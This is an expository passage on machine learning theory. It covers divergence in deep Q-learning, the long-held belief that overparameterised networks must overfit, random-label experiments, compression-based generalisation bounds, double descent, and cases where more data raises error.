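In 2013, Volodymyr Mnih and others introduced the *deep Q-network*, or DQN, which learned to play many Atari video games. It uses *Q-learning*, which estimates a value for each action in each state. The training target is computed as if the program will next take the action with the highest estimated value, whatever it actually does, so the method is off-policy. DQN also trains on stored experience from earlier policies, and it bootstraps. It therefore combines all three dangerous ingredients, and its approximator is nonlinear.

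van Hasselt and colleagues tested how dangerous the combination was in practice. They trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each, which makes more than 57,000 runs. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They called any estimate beyond that limit *soft divergence*.

No run diverged without bound, but value estimates exceeded the limit of 100 in 61 per cent of the runs with plain Q-learning. Estimates often rose above a million and then usually fell back below 100. Agents also tended to play worse in runs with impossible values.

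The later version of DQN takes its targets from a *target network*, a copy of the main network that is updated only occasionally. This made soft divergence much rarer, as did double Q-learning, which uses one network to choose the next action and the other to estimate its value. Separating the two reduces the tendency to pick whichever action the program happens to overestimate. With both methods, about 10 per cent of runs exceeded the limit.

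van Hasselt and colleagues had written down six hypotheses, five of which the results supported. They had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and to diverge less, but for plain Q-learning the opposite was true.

| Change to plain Q-learning | Runs with impossible values |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps of actual rewards instead of 1 | fell from 94% to 21% |
| Larger network | rose from 53% to 67% |
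| Replaying surprising experience more often | rose from 52% to 77% |

These results support the old diagnosis, because less bootstrapping helped and a more distorted sample of experience hurt. But they contradict the forecast that the combination would usually make deep networks diverge without limit. The larger networks achieved the best scores even though they were less stable.

### Partial explanations

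A small change to the two-state example reproduces the rise and fall. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second adjustable parameter u, so that the estimates became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and updated both states equally often. The estimates first seemed to diverge and then converged to zero. We can calculate that, with a discount of 0.9 and small steps, u moves towards 3 at a speed proportional to w², and w grows only while u is below about 2.35. The faster w grows, the sooner u passes that value and w starts to shrink, much as the oscillations at the edge of stability reduce the sharpness that causes them. The example shows that recovery is possible, but the results for larger networks suggest that extra parameters alone don't explain it.

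The target network is not a complete explanation either. In the two-state example, it slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. If the program trains fully between refreshes, it follows the same procedure Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used in 1996, and w still grows by 8 per cent with each refresh. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson proved convergence for several linear off-policy methods in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021), but they had to change how the target network is updated and add a penalty on large weights.

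Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, went further by covering nonlinear networks. They split the condition for stability into a part that off-policy sampling can violate and a part that nonlinearity can violate. They proved that *layer normalisation*, combined with a penalty on large weights, can control both. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network to a standard mean and spread for each input. Their method needs neither a target network nor a store of old experience.

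The two-state example shows why rescaling helps. Describe each state by a list of features of length 1, and let c be the overlap between the lists for A and B, which cannot exceed 1. Each update of A then multiplies the gap between its target and its estimate by

1 − α(1 − γc),

which is less than 1. In the original example the overlap is 2, because B's only feature is twice as large as A's, and the gap grows.

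Gallici and colleagues' method converged on Baird's example, where versions without these additions failed. On Atari games it was competitive with more complicated methods and ran up to 50 times faster than the traditional DQN. Their work offers the strongest of these explanations, but it concerns a redesigned network and does not show why the original DQN usually recovered. The method may also converge to inaccurate values.

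In *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, Manek and Kolter warn against assuming that penalties on large weights are enough. Such penalties can fix the standard counterexamples, but those are an easy test. All their rewards are zero, so pulling the weights towards zero also pulls them towards the correct answer.

The danger still matters when a program must learn from a fixed record of past decisions and cannot try an action it overrates. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through another two-state example that diverges, with a discount of 0.99, and cites 2021 experiments in which neural networks showed the same instability even after some pre-training of their internal features.

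## 1989 to 2025: Whether a model with more parameters than data must overfit

From the late 1980s, experts expected a network trained on a fixed set of labelled examples to overfit if it had more parameters than examples. They had two reasonable arguments, but their mistake was the opposite of the one in reinforcement learning, where people expected approximation to work in cases where it failed.

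### Ten examples for every weight

The first argument was based on counting weights and examples. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) studied networks of N threshold units with W weights. They proved that if such a network is trained on more than about (W/ε) log(N/ε) examples and gets all but a fraction ε/2 of them right, its error on new examples is almost certainly below ε. They also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer and some sources of data, any learning algorithm given fewer than about W/ε examples will fail a fixed share of the time to get the error below ε. Engineers took from this the rule of thumb that an error of 10 per cent requires ten examples per weight.

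Modern image networks break this rule by a wide margin. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. A network with 1.65 million weights has 33 for each training image.

The first half of Baum and Haussler's result rests on the VC dimension, which for such networks grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Brady Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, gives a standard form of the bound. With n examples and VC dimension d, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

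test error ≤ training error + √[(8d ln(2en/d) + 8 ln(4/δ))/n].

If d is 1.65 million, the square root stays above 100 per cent until n reaches about 72 million examples, and it falls to 10 per cent only at about 14 billion. With 50,000 images, the bound exceeds 100 per cent, so it places no limit on the error rate.

As with boosting, a large upper bound does not predict failure. Neal points out that predicting failure requires a lower bound for the kind of data people actually have. Baum and Haussler's converse is a lower bound, but it holds only for some distributions of examples, and the proof gives no reason to think that photographs follow one of them. Textbook authors still inferred failure from large upper bounds. Yaser Abu-Mostafa and co-authors admitted in 2012 that the VC bound was loose, but recommended it as "a guideline for generalization, relatively if not absolutely".

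### The supposed price of low bias

The second argument came from statistics. In 1992, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, asked what happens if one trains the same model on many training sets from the same source. At any given input, the predictions scatter around some average. The *bias* is the distance from that average to the truth, and the *variance* is the mean squared scatter. For squared error,

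expected error = bias² + variance + noise.

Suppose the true value is 10, there is no noise, and two equally likely training sets lead to predictions of 7 and 11. The average prediction is 9, so the squared bias is 1. The variance is 4, so the expected squared error is 5.

A small model cannot closely fit the true relationship, so its bias is high. A large one can fit the quirks of each training set, which suggests high variance. Geman and colleagues concluded that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance", and that in neural networks variance increases with the number of hidden units. But the bias-variance formula only adds the two terms, so it does not imply either conclusion, and both terms can fall together.

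In Geman and colleagues' own experiments on handwritten digits, nearest-neighbour and kernel methods behaved as expected, but the variance of the neural networks fell over roughly the last two thirds of the range of sizes, contrary to the claim that variance rises with size. They attributed this to convergence problems, and perhaps to stopping training early, and kept the claim. Their paper became one of the most cited in the field. Twenty-seven years after it appeared, Brady Neal measured bias and variance in modern networks on several image datasets and found that both decreased as the networks got wider.

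Wilson quotes the textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, which warns that a model that interpolates its training data, or fits it perfectly, has overfitted and "will typically generalize poorly".

### Those who saw otherwise

Boosting was one early anomaly, and some neural network researchers also doubted that a model with more parameters than data must overfit. In the mid-1990s Radford Neal (not the Neal whose thesis is mentioned above) studied networks with infinitely many hidden units. If each of H units contributes a random amount with variance 1/H to the output, the total variance is 1 whether H is ten or ten million. Making the network wider therefore hardly changes which functions it favours before it sees any data. As H grows to infinity, the network becomes a *Gaussian process*, a model that specifies how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are correlated. Gaussian processes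 often do best on small datasets. In 1995 David MacKay described using more parameters than data points as common practice among Bayesian statisticians. According to Wilson, the field's main conference had rejected Radford Neal's paper.

In 1995, after refereeing papers for the same conference, Leo Breiman published a list of questions he thought theorists should be working on. One was why heavily parameterised neural networks do not overfit the data. Evidently practitioners already knew that these networks often didn't overfit.

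Soon afterwards, Peter Bartlett partly answered the question. For networks of smooth S-shaped units, he proved a bound on error on new data that depends on the size of the weights entering each unit, not their number. By this measure, a network with a million tiny weights can be simpler than one with a hundred huge ones. The bound helped explain why weight decay and early stopping work, since both keep weights small. It did not apply to the ReLU networks that later became standard.

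### Training on random labels

A very simple experiment made the question urgent. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image networks after replacing the label of every training image with a random one. They changed nothing else, including the step sizes. The labels no longer had any relation to the images, so the researchers expected training to fail or at least to slow down badly.

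| Network (CIFAR-10) | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

With true labels, all four networks reached zero training error. With random labels, their training error was within 1 per cent of zero, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. A network trained on random labels can only guess among the ten classes on new images, which gives a test error of 90 per cent. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels. The networks could also fit images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were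 random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose gradually with the share of random ones.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that fitting any labels takes surprisingly few weights. For n examples with d input values each, a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d:

1. Use d weights to turn each image into a single number, chosen so that no two images get the same one, and sort the images by it.
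2. Give the network n hidden units with thresholds placed so that the first image activates only the first unit, the second image the first two, and so on.
3. Set the output weights one at a time. Each new image activates exactly one new unit, whose weight can correct the output for that image without disturbing the earlier ones.

For their version of CIFAR-10 this comes to 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of what the smallest network in the table has.

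The experiment refutes any explanation of good generalisation that applies equally to true and random labels. Explanations based on the VC dimension do, because it is a property of the model class. The same is true of *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class can fit random labels and so is close to its maximum here. *Uniform stability*, which measures how much the trained model can change when one example is replaced, depends on the algorithm but not on the labels. The same training procedure also fit the random labels, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) observe in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. This counts against defending capacity-based explanations on the grounds that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what the network can represent. They also report Mikhail Belkin's caveat that the experiment does not rule out bounds that depend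 on the data, such as margin bounds.

Another common explanation was *regularisation*, the use of methods that discourage complicated fits. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training networks without it. When they removed weight decay and random cropping of the images, the small Inception network's test error rose from 10.95 to 14.25 per cent. On ImageNet, removing regularisation raised the error more, from 22.16 to 40.20 per cent, but guessing would have given 99.9 per cent. Regularisation therefore helps, but it does not explain the difference between learning and memorising.

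*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that training works just as well on random labels, so we may learn nothing about generalisation from a proof that training converges. Training on random labels can still help a network that later trains on real ones, because the weights align with the main directions of variation in the images, as *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found.

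### Choosing among exact fits

When a model can fit the data in many ways, the *implicit bias* of gradient descent determines which fit it reaches. In linear models this bias is known exactly. Suppose a model has two weights and is trained on one example, with inputs (1, 2) and correct output 5. The weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) both fit it perfectly, as do infinitely many other pairs. If the weights start at zero, every gradient step is a multiple of the input (1, 2), so training ends at (1, 2). This is the *minimum-norm solution*, the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is 5 here compared with 25 for (5, 0). With more examples, every step is a combination of their inputs, so training still ends at the minimum-norm solution.

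Zhang and colleagues found that such solutions can predict very well. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a kernel method that fit the training data exactly had a test error of 1.2 per cent, and adding a penalty on the weights did not reduce it. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6 per cent but raised the solution's norm from about 220 to 390. So a small norm does not reliably indicate low test error when the inputs change.

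### Why narrowing the class may not help

Many theorists tried to repair the classical bounds by counting only the rules that training picks. They still relied on *uniform convergence*, which requires training error and true error to be close for every rule in the class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first checked how some of the new bounds changed as the number of training examples, n, grew. In a five-layer network trained on MNIST one image at a time, test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At those rates, 16 times as much data would reduce the error by 70 per cent and raise the bounds more than sixfold. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

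They then constructed a linear problem on which no refinement can help. Each input has a few useful coordinates and a very large number D of noise coordinates. After one pass of gradient descent, the useful coordinates of any example add 4 to the score of the correct label. On a new example, the noise coordinates add a random amount that is almost always much smaller than 4 if D is large enough compared with n, so the classifier is nearly always right. On a training example, the noise coordinates add about 32 more, because the weights include that example's own noise.

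Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the score to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets the entire reversed set wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed set was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. Uniform convergence has to cover nearly all likely training sets and all the classifiers they lead to, so it also has to cover this classifier's failure on the reversed set. The best possible bound is then close to 100 per cent, even though every classifier still under consideration has a tiny test error.

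A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units behaved similarly. It learned to tell whether a point in 1,000 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.1, and its error on random new points was low. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point onto the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points.

These are constructed problems, and the result covers two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. It leaves open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with weight decay. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that ordinary deep networks also learn something simple plus much harmless fine detail. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with a good bound, but that bound does not apply to the original classifier.

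### Wilson's case that nothing needed rethinking

Wilson accepts the experiments but rejects the conclusion in the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper. He argues that theorists had owned suitable tools for decades. One is the *countable-hypothesis bound*. Before seeing the data, give every possible rule h a weight P(h), such that the weights add up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

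test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)].

The proof starts with a single rule fixed in advance. The chance that its training error is too low by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). A separate t is then chosen for each rule so that this bound equals P(h)δ. Summing the bounds over all rules shows that the chance of any rule's error being too low by its own t or more is at most δ.

The bound depends on the weight P given to the chosen rule, not on the number of rules. A natural choice is to halve the weight for each extra bit needed to describe the rule. A network that compresses to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, then has ln(1/P) of about 5,545. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square-root term in the bound is 0.236. If the training error is 10 per cent, the test error is at most 33.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Without compression, 1.65 million parameters of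 32 bits each would give a square-root term of about 19, or 1,900 per cent.

The same calculation distinguishes true labels from random ones, which the VC bound could not do. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them all generally can't be compressed to less than that. The bound on its test error is then 107 per cent, which is vacuous, as it should be when generalisation is impossible.

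PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single rules to distributions over rules. If many neighbouring parameter settings work equally well, specifying one takes fewer bits because it doesn't have to be precise.

Wilson recommends a very flexible model with a *soft* preference for simple solutions, meaning that it favours them without ruling out others. His penalised polynomial of order 150, for example, can follow a simple trend or fit pure noise. A Gaussian process reproduces the results of Zhang and colleagues' experiment with partly random labels, reaching zero training error while gradually losing accuracy. Neural networks are therefore not the only models that can overfit noise and still predict well.

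### What the 16.6 per cent bound certifies

Deep networks had no non-vacuous generalization bounds until 2017, when Gintare Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained them on a two-class version of MNIST. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave bounds for a realistic problem, but described them as "far from tight".

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues improved on earlier bounds by making the networks much more compressible. They restricted training to a small number of random directions in parameter space, rounded the resulting coordinates to a few values and encoded those efficiently. Their best MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes. Wilson cites their upper bound of 16.6 per cent on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters.

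Lotfi and colleagues themselves qualify that figure. They first trained a network on part of the data, then counted only the bits needed to describe further changes to it, using the remaining images to measure the error. The network needed almost no further changes, so the bound amounts to an ordinary test on held-out images with a safety margin, and does not explain how the first network learned.

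| Dataset | Bound with P fixed before any training | Bound with P based on part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The bounds in the middle column cover the whole of learning. The CIFAR-10 bound of 58.2 per cent is well below the 90 per cent error rate of random guessing, but far above the error of a good network. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet lowered the bound to 35.1 per cent. With shuffled labels, the bound was 100 per cent at every level of compression that Lotfi and colleagues tried.

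### Why training finds compressible networks

The bounds apply to a network that has already been trained and compressed. They would also hold for a network found by luck, so they don't explain why training finds a compressible one. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a related objection. The classical theorems justify preferring small classes of rules without assuming that the world is simple, but a compression bound is tight only if some rule that is short in the chosen code also fits the data, which depends on the problem. Lotfi and colleagues argue that real data is highly structured, which is plausible but an extra assumption.

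The bound also depends on the choice of code. Wilson replies that switching programming languages changes the description length by a few kilobytes at most, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. But for CIFAR-10, a single kilobyte can add more than 20 percentage points to a bound near zero. The bound remains valid for any code fixed in advance, but it may be too loose to be useful.

Wilson offers a reason why training might find simple solutions. Parameter settings that generalise well tend to lie in flat regions, where small changes barely affect the loss, and these regions may take up far more of the space than the settings that overfit. If so, almost any method that finds a low loss would end up in a flat region. In experiments he cites, even drawing parameters at random until the loss was low produced networks that generalised competitively. Lotfi and colleagues likewise obtained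 nearly the same CIFAR-10 bound with small random batches (74.7 per cent) as with full-batch gradient descent (75.3 per cent), so the randomness of the batches cannot be the main cause of good generalisation.

This is evidence about where good solutions lie, which goes beyond certification. It does not explain why they take up so much room on real problems, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased toward compressible solutions. He says recent bounds can become tighter as models grow. Lotfi and colleagues, however, list as a limitation that their bounds favour smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better.

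## 1989 to 2026: Double descent, and when more data makes a model worse

Large networks can predict well after fitting their training data exactly, but test error is often worst near the interpolation threshold, where an exact fit first becomes possible. Error falls again as the model grows beyond that threshold. Researchers have called this pattern *double descent* since 2018. It contradicts the textbook prediction that a model only gets worse as it grows past its best size. A physics journal had already published an example in 1989.

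### Why the early results changed few minds

Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, traced the effect to F. Vallet and others, who trained linear classifiers on artificial data by least squares, taking the minimum-norm solution when many solutions fitted the data exactly. Error peaked when the number of examples equalled the number of features, and fell on both sides. Pattern recognition researchers called this effect *peaking*. In 1990 Manfred Opper and others derived the same behaviour mathematically for very large systems. In 2000 Robert Duin published curves for real data that look much like those that became famous two decades later. Marina Skurichina and Duin also improved a classifier at the peak by adding features made of random numbers.

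Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named it double descent and suggested why so few people had noticed it. Classical statisticians mostly worked with a small, fixed set of features. Those who used richer models nearly always added a penalty, which flattens the peak in test error. Neural network researchers usually ended training when test error stopped improving, which has a similar effect. The peak is also narrow enough to miss if one tries only a few model sizes.

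The early results were also easy to dismiss as a defect of one method. Duin found no peak with support vector machines, which look for the linear boundary with the largest margin. Vallet and others had already found that a penalty helped. Anyone who ran into the problem therefore had a remedy and little reason to explore much larger models.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, add a reason based on how statisticians measured error. Much of the older theory tested models on the training inputs, with fresh noisy outputs. A model that fits the training data exactly predicts the old output at each input, so its expected squared error on the fresh one is twice the noise variance. This is true of every exact fit, whatever the model's size, so error measured this way cannot show a second descent.

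### Experiments with size, training time and data

Belkin and colleagues' clearest experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and a network whose first layer was random and fixed, so training it amounted to linear regression on N random features. As N grew, test error fell, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the classifier was no better than guessing. Beyond the peak, error fell sharply and ended below its lowest value before the peak. They found similar curves for images, speech and text, and for ordinary networks with one hidden layer. With 4,000 digits in ten classes, such a network needed about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units, to interpolate the data, because it had to fit ten outputs for each example. By the same count, a network would need about a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet, so many successful image networks were still on the classical side of the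 peak.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, extended this to modern architectures. They varied the width of an 18-layer residual network and a five-layer convolutional network, both trained on small photographs, and the size of transformers that translated between languages. In some experiments they added label noise by replacing up to 20 per cent of the training labels with wrong ones. With clean labels on CIFAR-10, test error only plateaued near the threshold, but the plateau grew into a peak as they added noise. A peak appeared without added noise on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and in translation. Random cropping and similar changes to the images made the training set harder to fit, and moved both the threshold and the peak towards larger networks.

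They proposed that the key quantity is the *effective model complexity*, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. It depends on training time as well as network size, which suggested two more experiments.

In one experiment, they kept a large network fixed and trained it for longer. With noisy labels, test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and fell again. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, studied this in a seven-layer network trained on images, 30 per cent of them wrongly labelled. For the first 100 passes through the data, the network learned only the correctly labelled images. It then learned the wrong labels as well, and test loss rose until about pass 7,000, then fell. Two smaller networks fitted the wrong labels equally well without a second descent, so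 an exact fit is not enough to cause one. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that the effect disappears below a critical level of label noise.

In the other experiment, they varied the number of training examples. More data moves the peak towards larger models, because fitting more examples takes more capacity. A transformer that is well past the peak with 4,000 sentence pairs can be at the peak with 18,000. For some sizes, the model trained on 18,000 pairs translated worse than the one trained on 4,000.

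Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesise that greater complexity helps well below the threshold and well above it, and may help or hurt in between. They do not specify how wide this middle region is, so the hypothesis is hard to refute. Their experiments are more convincing, and refute both the classical rule that models get worse beyond a certain size and the practitioners' rule that larger models are always better. However, OpenAI's *Deep double descent* notes that the peak appears in networks trained without early stopping or regularisation, and most developers use one or the other.

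### The error of minimum-norm regression

Linear regression is simple enough to show the cause. Suppose the only training example has one feature, with the value 0.1, and its output contains a noise of 1. An exact fit must reproduce the noise, so the weight is off by 10. If we add a second feature with the value 1, the minimum-norm solution spreads the correction over both weights, and the combined length of their errors is only about 1. At the threshold, only one exact fit exists, and it may need enormous weights to reproduce the noise. With more features, many exact fits exist, including some with small weights. When Belkin and colleagues fitted a curve through ten points, the weights had a norm of 695 with 40 random features and 159 with 4,000.

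Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the expected error exactly. Trevor Hastie is a co-author of the textbook that had warned against exact fits. In the simplest case, there are n examples with p independent features of equal variance, and the true output is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The *signal* is the sum of the squared true weights, and the noise is measured by its variance. When n and p are large and their ratio is g = p/n, the average squared gap between the prediction and the noiseless truth is

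noise × g/(1 − g) if g is below 1,

signal × (1 − 1/g) + noise/(g − 1) if g is above 1.

Below the threshold, noise is the only source of error. Above it, the examples span only n of the p directions, and the minimum-norm solution sets the weights in all other directions to zero, which loses a fraction 1 − 1/g of the signal. The error from noise falls as g grows, because each exact fit can spread the noise over more weights.

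With a signal of 5 and a noise of 1, the formulas give the first three columns of results below. We calculate the last column for a fit with a penalty on the squared weights, choosing the penalty's strength to give the lowest error.

| p/n | Lost signal | Noise | Total error | Total error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
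| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 4.19 |

The total error shows double descent, but in the second descent it never falls as low as the error of the best small model. The lowest error above the threshold is 3.47, at a ratio of about 1.8, compared with 1.00 at a ratio of 0.5 and less at smaller ratios. The error of very large models approaches 5, the same as always predicting zero. With the best penalty, the error has no peak.

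This comparison unfairly favours small models, because the formulas assume that the truth depends only on the features in the model, however few there are. In practice, a small model usually leaves out something relevant. Hastie and colleagues also analysed that case. If the features outside the model carry a share (1 + g)^(−1.5) of the signal, which shrinks as the model grows, we calculate that the best model below the threshold has an error of 4.93. A model with 3.5 times as many features as examples has a lower error of 4.33, though neither model does much better than predicting zero.

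Large models have a much stronger advantage when the output depends on a few hidden quantities and every feature is a noisy reading of them, like one of many imprecise thermometers in the same room. Each new feature improves the estimate of the hidden quantities. Hastie and colleagues found that, for natural choices of the settings, error keeps falling beyond the threshold and is lowest with infinitely many features. In very large models of this kind, the best penalty is zero. Researchers see similar behavior in neural networks, and the assumed structure is plausible for photographs, in which thousands of pixels depend on a few objects.

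### When an exact fit is harmless

In 2020 Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler worked out when minimum-norm regression can fit noisy data exactly at almost no cost, which they called *benign overfitting*. The answer depends on how the variance of the features is distributed over independent directions. Suppose there are k strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The fit is harmless if

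- k is much smaller than the number of examples n
- the effective number of weak directions, R, is much larger than n
- the total variance in all directions is much less than n times the largest variance in any one.

R is the squared sum of the weak variances divided by the sum of their squares, so it equals the number of weak directions if they all have the same variance. Up to a constant factor, the noise then adds

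noise × (k/n + n/R)

to the error.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 10 strong directions with a variance of 1 each, and a million weak ones with a variance of 1/100,000 each, which add up to only 10. The first term is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent of the noise, and the second is 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1 per cent. The model predicts mainly from the strong directions and uses the weak ones to fit the noise. Each training example has its own pattern in the weak directions, and a new example's pattern has almost no overlap with any of these, so the fitted noise hardly affects new predictions. Nagarajan and Kolter's noise coordinates worked in the same way. With only 2,000 weak directions, the second term would rise to 50 per cent.

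Many exact fits don't meet these demanding conditions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes two other outcomes. In *tempered* overfitting, the predictions are roughly right, but the fitted noise causes errors that more data doesn't remove. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training example behaves like this. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, the rule will be wrong about 10 per cent of the time, even with so many examples that the nearest one is practically identical to the new case. In *catastrophic* overfitting, the model fits every training point but is wrong nearly everywhere else, as happens at the peak of double descent.

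A curve that passes through all its training points, like the earlier one through ten points, can match the true curve well or badly. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) describes a polynomial of degree 1,000, trained by gradient descent, that passed through all its training points and still followed the true curve closely. Lavie and colleagues explain a similar result with Legendre polynomials, a standard set of building blocks for curves. In the polynomials' usual scaling, high-degree terms need larger weights to have the same effect, so the minimum-norm solution uses low degrees for the main shape and high degrees only for what is left over. They had to choose the number of terms carefully below the threshold, but any number far above it worked well, although the result then depended somewhat on the scaling.

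### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

Curth and colleagues accept these curves but dispute that they contradict the classical trade-off. In their experiment with decision trees, Belkin and colleagues grew a single tree until it fitted the data. Growing it further was no longer useful, so they added more trees and averaged the predictions. The horizontal axis showed the total number of leaves throughout, but the second descent began exactly where they switched from growing one tree to averaging several. Curth and colleagues varied the size and number of trees separately. They found that larger trees gave an ordinary U-shaped or L-shaped curve when the number of trees was fixed, and that adding trees of a fixed size only helped. They could also move or remove the peak by starting to average earlier. Boosted trees behaved in the same way.

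Comesaña Cimadevila (2025), in *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning*, repeated the test on DNA from 500 samples of tuberculosis bacteria, predicting which ones resist the drug isoniazid. For a single tree, the mean squared error fell from 0.137 with two leaves to 0.107 with 20, then rose to 0.194 when the limit was 500. With 100 leaves per tree, going from one tree to 50 lowered the error from 0.136 to 0.097. Double descent appeared only when the study combined the two changes. The objection is convincing for decision trees, but the results for boosting are harder to interpret, because adding rounds lowered the error in one experiment and raised it in another.

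Linear regression is less straightforward, because Belkin and colleagues changed only the number of features and used the minimum-norm solution throughout. Curth and colleagues proved that, past the threshold, this solution is equivalent to first compressing all the features into n combinations, without using the outputs, and then fitting n weights to those combinations. Extra features therefore improve the combinations without adding fitted weights. Curth and colleagues produced curves with several peaks, and chose where the peaks appeared, by controlling when they added fitted weights and when they added features.

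They also proposed a better measure of complexity, the *effective number of parameters* a model uses on new inputs. When they plotted error against it, the double descent curves became the classical U shape. For the example in the table, this number is n times the noise column, because the noise there is 1. With 1,000 examples, it is 10,000 at a ratio of 1.1 and only 250 at a ratio of 5. But this makes the measure proportional to the part of the error caused by noise, so that part cannot show a second descent when plotted against it. The measure correctly describes what happens, but one has to analyse the trained model to obtain it. Engineers who followed the classical advice counted parameters in advance, and that count gave them the wrong forecast.

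Curth and colleagues limited their claim to methods other than deep learning, and the network experiments suggest that they were right to do so. Belkin and colleagues did change their method at the threshold, starting each network from the weights of a smaller one below it and from random weights above it. But when they used random starts at every size, double descent still appeared, though the results were noisier. Nakkiran and colleagues changed only the width of their networks. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) did the same and found the same shape in residual networks with 20 per cent label noise. In the experiments on training time, even the width stayed fixed, and neither these nor the width experiments involved a switch to averaging. A wide network may still be simpler in effect than its parameter count suggests. That would fit the spirit of Curth and colleagues'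 argument, but it would not make the second descent an illusion.

### How more examples can raise the error

Classical statisticians and neural network researchers disagreed about larger models, but both believed that more data helps. The formula for minimum-norm regression refutes this directly. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, and the signal and noise are 5 and 1 as before. The table then gives these errors:

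| Examples | 200 | 500 | 909 | 1,111 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm fit | 4.25 | 3.50 | 10.45 | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| With the best penalty | 4.19 | 3.11 | 1.98 | 1.59 | 0.74 |

Going from 500 to 909 examples triples the error of the minimum-norm fit, because the model has few spare weights left to spread the noise over. With the best penalty, every increase in data reduces the error. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) points out that Nakkiran and colleagues could not reproduce the harm from extra data at any model size when they stopped training early.

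In *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019), Loog, Viering and Mey reported that most researchers they talked to took it for granted that average performance improves with more data. They also cited a 2014 textbook in which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David wrote that error must start falling once the number of examples exceeds the VC dimension. A *learning curve* shows a method's expected error for each number of training examples, averaged over all the training sets it might receive. The curve is *monotone* if it never rises.

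Loog and colleagues refuted the general belief using single-parameter models. One of their examples fits a line through the origin, y = wx, by least squares. Nearly all the data points are x = 0.1, y = 1, for which the best slope is 10, but one in 100,000 is x = 1, y = 1, for which the best slope is 1.

The rare point has a much larger x, so a single copy pulls the slope far from 10. If a training set of n examples contains one copy, the squared error on the common point is

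0.81/(1 + 0.01(n − 1))².

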